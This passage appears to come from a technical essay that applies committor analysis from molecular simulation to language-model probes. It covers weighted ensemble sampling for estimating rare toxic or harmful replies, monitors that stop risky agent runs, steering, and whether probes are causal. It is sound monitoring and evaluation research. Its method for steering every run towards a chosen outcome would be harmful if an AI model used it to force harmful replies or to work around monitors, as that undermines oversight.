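Even a coordinate that matches the average committor well may not give an accurate energy barrier. *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* cites earlier work on pure nickel in which the size of a cluster's crystalline core correlated well with the average committor, yet the barrier calculated along it was significantly too low. Rates are very sensitive to errors in the barrier. According to Ruoff, a change of about 4.2 kilojoules per mole at 300 K changes the rate by a factor of 5.4. He also reports a calculation for alanine dipeptide in which a poor coordinate gave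 a rate that was off by a factor of more than 1,000. That calculation used a form of metadynamics that speeds up transitions, then converts the shortened waiting times back to real ones.

### Rare outcomes in language models

For a common outcome of a language model, nobody needs a coordinate to estimate the frequency, because one can generate complete replies and count. If the outcome occurs once in 100,000 replies, counting becomes expensive. Liu and colleagues address this with *weighted ensemble* sampling, a method from molecular simulation that concentrates computation on promising prefixes:

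1. Start N copies of the prompt, called walkers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every walker to the next checkpoint by ordinary sampling.
3. Sort the resulting prefixes into bins according to some coordinate.
4. Give each occupied bin about the same number of walkers by drawing prefixes from it in proportion to their weights. Divide the bin's total weight equally among the walkers drawn.
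5. Repeat until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of those that show the rare outcome.

#### Why any coordinate gives the right average

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased (right on average) for any coordinate. Suppose a bin contains one prefix with weight 0.03 and committor 0.1, and another with weight 0.01 and committor 0.5. Together they contribute 0.03 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.008 to the estimated probability. Each draw picks the first prefix with probability 0.75, so the average committor of a drawn walker is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2. The bin's total weight is still 0.04, so its average contribution after the draws is still 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008.

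The coordinate does affect how much the estimate varies from run to run. If a bin has total weight W and receives n walkers, the drawing step adds a variance of

W²V/n

where V is the weighted variance of the committor among the prefixes in the bin. In the example, V = 0.03. With a single walker, the bin's contribution would have a standard deviation of 0.007, almost as large as the contribution itself. If both prefixes had a committor of 0.2, V would be zero and the drawing step would add no error. The random text that the model writes between checkpoints adds a second source of variance.

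V measures the same thing as σ² in the committor test. Liu and colleagues point out that the coordinate can have any scale, provided it groups prefixes with similar committors. A committor coordinate with narrow bins does this.

#### Three coordinates compared

In one experiment, a small model continued a children's story, and the rare outcome was a continuation that an automatic classifier scored as toxic. For the prompt in the table, plain sampling produced this outcome about once in 80,000 attempts. The efficiency is the number of samples plain sampling would need, divided by the number weighted ensemble sampling needs for the same precision.

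| Coordinate | Efficiency relative to plain sampling | Runs that estimated a probability of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.18× | 91.2% |
| Classifier score of the text so far | 0.38× | 5.9% |
| Hidden states early on, then the score | 2.16× | 2.9% |

The random coordinate shows that an unbiased method may be of little use in practice. Most runs found no toxic story, and the few that did overestimated the probability about twentyfold, so the average over all runs was still of the right order of magnitude.

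The classifier score is the case most relevant to accurate probes. It separates finished stories perfectly, since it defines which of them count as toxic. But it was less efficient than plain sampling when used as a coordinate for unfinished stories. Liu and colleagues explain that the score measures how toxic the text already is, and an opening may show no sign of where the story is heading.

The best coordinate grouped prefixes by their hidden states, averaged over the generated tokens, then switched to the score at the eighth checkpoint. A version that used only the latest token's activations from one layer was no better than plain sampling (1.01×), but adding the final layer's activations raised this to 2.02×. These figures are approximate because they come from one prompt and the plain-sampling estimate is based on about 13 toxic stories.

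Results for harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B support the same conclusion. In three categories of request, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was off by an average of 32% to 61% with the score alone and 14% to 26% with hidden states followed by the score. Each average is over five runs.

*Weighted ensemble* (2022), a review of the mathematics, also recommends defining bins by what is likely to happen next. For reaction rates, the ideal bins are intervals of a function that describes how much a state is expected to add to the future flow into B. *Reducing Weighted Ensemble Variance With Optimal Trajectory Management* (2025) estimates this function from a preliminary simulation and assigns more trajectories to regions where the outcome is most uncertain. Any coordinate gives the right average, but an efficient one has to contain information similar to the committor's.

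### When individual states matter

#### Alarms

A monitor that stops risky runs decides on each run separately, so errors no longer cancel. Suppose stopping a run has a loss of 1 and a harmful outcome has a loss of 4. Stopping a run is then worthwhile if its probability of harm is above 0.25. If half the runs at some probe value have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the monitor assigns them all the average of 0.5 and stops them all, for a loss of 1 per run. Stopping only the dangerous half would reduce the average loss to 0.7 per run.

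The spread would do no harm if the two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, because stopping every run would then be right. An alarm with a fixed threshold can therefore use an imperfect committor coordinate, as long as it rarely gives the same value to states on opposite sides of the threshold. This may still be hard to achieve, since early stopping for coding agents would need a within-task AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 to be worthwhile.

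#### Timing an intervention

To find the moment of commitment, one has to follow q along a single run and see when it moves close to 0 or 1. A probe that gives the same value to a settled prefix and an undecided one cannot locate that moment, even if its values are right on average.

The same information would help decide when an intervention is worthwhile. Sadeghi and Becker asked three language models 4,000 trivia questions and steered them towards saying "I don't know". They took one answer by greedy decoding and five by sampling, and looked at questions for which none of the six was correct. Steering had much more effect where the model's answers varied. When at most two of the samples repeated the greedy answer, it raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. When at least four did, the rise was only 2 to 5 points. Using a probe to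 choose which questions to steer met the criteria set in advance for only one of the three models.

#### Controlling the outcome

Some methods need the value of q itself. *Committors and Reaction Rates from Trial Functions That Violate the Boundary Conditions* (2026) mentions that the committor provides the optimal control for producing transitions, through a formula known as Doob's h-transform. For text, the formula multiplies the probability of each next token by

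q(after the token)/q(before the token)

In the earlier example, a prefix has q = 0.31. One token has probability 0.7 and leads to q = 0.1, and the other has probability 0.3 and leads to q = 0.8. The formula changes their probabilities to 0.7 × 0.1/0.31 ≈ 0.23 and 0.3 × 0.8/0.31 ≈ 0.77. Applying it at every step makes every run end in B, with exactly the same mix of runs as those that would have reached B anyway. If a probe gave both continuations the same value, the method could not favour either.

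### Prediction without explanation

One can also make the opposite objection, that the committor may predict the outcome perfectly without explaining it. The committor always satisfies the committor test, because all states on one of its level sets have the same q by definition. A neural network that reproduced it exactly would also be a perfect coordinate, but we might still not know why one reply ends in refusal and another in compliance.

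*Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* uses the committor, which gives no direct physical insight, to judge variables that do. In the alloy, the chemical order of the clusters provides the explanation, and the committor confirms it. A probe could likewise provide an explanation for a language model if its direction had a known meaning, such as whether the model regards a request as harmful.

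The committor also gives no timescale on its own, as Ruoff notes. Two prefixes may both have q = 0.5 even though one will settle at the next word and the other only after a thousand more words.

A more basic criticism concerns the choice of end states. *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016) disputes that the committor is the perfect reaction coordinate, partly because it requires defining A and B first. The paper argues that, for an important class of problems, the analysis should identify the states instead. Refusal and compliance raise a similar difficulty, since a model can also give a partial or evasive answer. The committor then depends on how the judge classifies such answers.

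#### Whether the network uses the direction

Neither endpoint accuracy nor the committor test shows that the network uses the direction a probe reads. Both compare probe values with outcomes without changing the activations. Suppose a quantity v determines the outcome, and the network also stores a copy of v in an activation that no later layer reads. A probe on the copy passes the committor test with σ = 0, but changing the copy has no effect on the reply.

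In experiments on finished predictions, the layers where probes are most accurate are not always the layers where changing the activations most affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied an image model trained to count objects. In the final layers, linear probes on the parts of the image containing objects predicted the count with over 90% accuracy, but swapping in activations from an image with a different count no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but swapping the activations did change the answer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) found that the best layer for steering Llama-3.1-8B can come well before the best layer for detecting a behaviour.

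An accurate probe may give weight to an activation just to cancel noise. Suppose one activation contains a signal plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, although the second carries no information about the signal. Steering along the probe's direction would change both activations. Sadeghi and Becker make the more general point that the weights that best detect a difference between two classes are not the direction along which the classes differ.

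Inspecting the weights does not settle the question either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) split a truth probe into features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many components, with only a few active at a time. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour, and identifying those required switching features off. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an earlier method that removes the probe's direction from the activations and measures how much the model's performance changes.

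A similar experiment can test a committor coordinate using rollouts. One could shift a prefix's activations along the probe's direction until the probe value rises from r₁ to r₂, generate rollouts, and check whether the share that complies moves to the level normally found at r₂. If the share does not move, the network may not use that direction or may store the same information elsewhere. Even if the share does move, the shift may simply have disrupted the model. Sadeghi and Becker control for this by comparing directions at strengths that change the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

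A probe used only for forecasting does not need to pass such an experiment, because its value only has to vary with whatever the network does use. Further training could break that link, so the probe would need a new committor test after every model update.
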